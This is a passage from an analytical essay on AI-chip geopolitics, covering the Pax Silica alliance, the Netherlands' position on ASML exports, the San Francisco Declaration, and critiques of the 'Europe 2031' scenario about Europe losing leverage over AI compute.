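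The Netherlands did not join Pax Silica at first. It signed in Washington on 23 June, the same week its ministers were there lobbying against the bill on ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said membership would strengthen the country's trading position (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026). The European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

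The June order was still keeping Fable 5 out of Europe on both dates, and European governments responded by moving closer to Washington. They may have reasoned that members would get better treatment next time.

On 15 November ten members, including Japan and South Korea, signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. It proposes working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and security. The Netherlands did not sign that day, but Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* reported that it was expected to sign within days, together with the EU, Germany and Sweden.

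The signatories want to prevent anyone from using sensitive technologies for "undue economic leverage", according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. These technologies include materials, components and the means of production, so they could easily include photoresist and HBM. A Japanese or Korean government that withheld them from the United States would be doing what it had just promised to oppose. But the signatories also promise joint efforts against economic coercion, and a Korean minister could quote that promise in a dispute over American tariffs.

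The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding, as Key4biz notes, so a supplier could leave or ignore the group without breaking a treaty. The declaration also provides no money. At a briefing soon after the launch, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, could say little about what members would have to do beyond sharing information. A researcher quoted in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called the group "largely symbolic".

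The group could still make a joint threat harder to organise. Dutch, Japanese and South Korean officials will now meet regularly with American officials to discuss supply chains. If members share information about stocks, orders and bottlenecks, the United States will learn where it is vulnerable, much as access to SWIFT's records let it monitor payments, and can start to fix the problem. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate Pax Silica declaration that favours growth over strict AI regulation. Any supplier that signed it would have trouble demanding safety tests as a condition of selling its chips.

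### The Europe 2031 scenario

In June 2026, days before the United States suspended Fable 5, a group of European researchers and investors published *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a fictional account of how Europe could lose its influence over AI. The story starts in January 2025, when the United States has 17.3 gigawatts of AI compute and Europe has 1.4. By the end, the gap exceeds 200 gigawatts.

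Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes two failures that lead up to the crisis. In 2028 Washington forces the Dutch to stop ASML's exports of older machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and Europe gets nothing in return. In 2029 the United States begins rationing use of its best AI models and puts most of Europe in the second tier, which halves the computing power Europeans get from American cloud companies. The EU tries to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but the vote falls short of a qualified majority.

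*Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) retells the story's final crisis, which comes in 2031. The American vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany, demands control of ASML, and threatens to cut off Europe's access to American computing power if they refuse. Europe, whose economy by then depends on that computing power, gives in.

The threat in the story is plausible, because losing computing power would hurt Europe long before a Dutch ban on new machines hurt American chipmakers. But a government that seized ASML would still need the cooperation of Zeiss, Trumpf and several thousand engineers in Veldhoven. The story is also a warning written to persuade, and its invented vote is not evidence of how real governments would behave. Governments were more united in the dispute of January 2026 than the characters are in the story.

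The scenario's proposal for avoiding this outcome is that the Netherlands, Germany and France build a small coalition with countries such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Members would use their positions in the supply chain to secure access to the best models or to demand safer ones. They might also mediate between the United States and China, which is possibly their most important role, according to the summary. The coalition would include all three chip suppliers as well as Germany, whose mirrors and lasers are essential to ASML. The proposal does not specify who would bear the retaliation or how members would stop one another from making separate deals.

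The scenario also recommends a huge expansion of data centres in Europe, built with American companies in exchange for guaranteed access to their models. The Substack writer frederike criticises this plan, calculating that Europe would need 55 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031 to reach the proposed 15% of the world total. Running that much compute all year would take about 480 terawatt-hours, more than Germany's electricity consumption in 2024.

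Frederike makes two objections that apply to the coalition itself. Its members would be competing for the same scarce chips while trying to bargain together. And a guarantee of access would last only as long as Washington gave up nothing by honouring it, as in the scenario, when the United States starts rationing. The competition for chips seriously weakens a joint threat because it gives the United States an ideal way to reward a member that leaves the coalition. An offer to deliver South Korea's promised Nvidia processors early could be worth more to Seoul than its share of what the coalition might win.

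Her point about guarantees is weaker. Every agreement between states depends on the consequences of breaking it, and a coalition that kept the ability to withhold parts or photoresist could punish a broken promise.

Other critics told Schaefer that the paper's priorities were wrong. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that the consequences for safety were a reason for Europe not to copy the American model of huge data centres. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought that partnerships with American companies would give a false sense of security. He wanted Europe to build instead on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised AI models. Meyers's advice is more useful to the three suppliers, since it would protect the positions that other countries cannot easily replace.

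Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the scenario, defended the data centres by pointing out that in the worst case Europe could cut off their electricity. Cutting the power would work much faster than anything the Dutch could do with ASML, and it would stop accelerators that were already running. But the scenario's planners want those data centres mainly to run AI for Europeans, so European companies and hospitals would be among the first to lose service.
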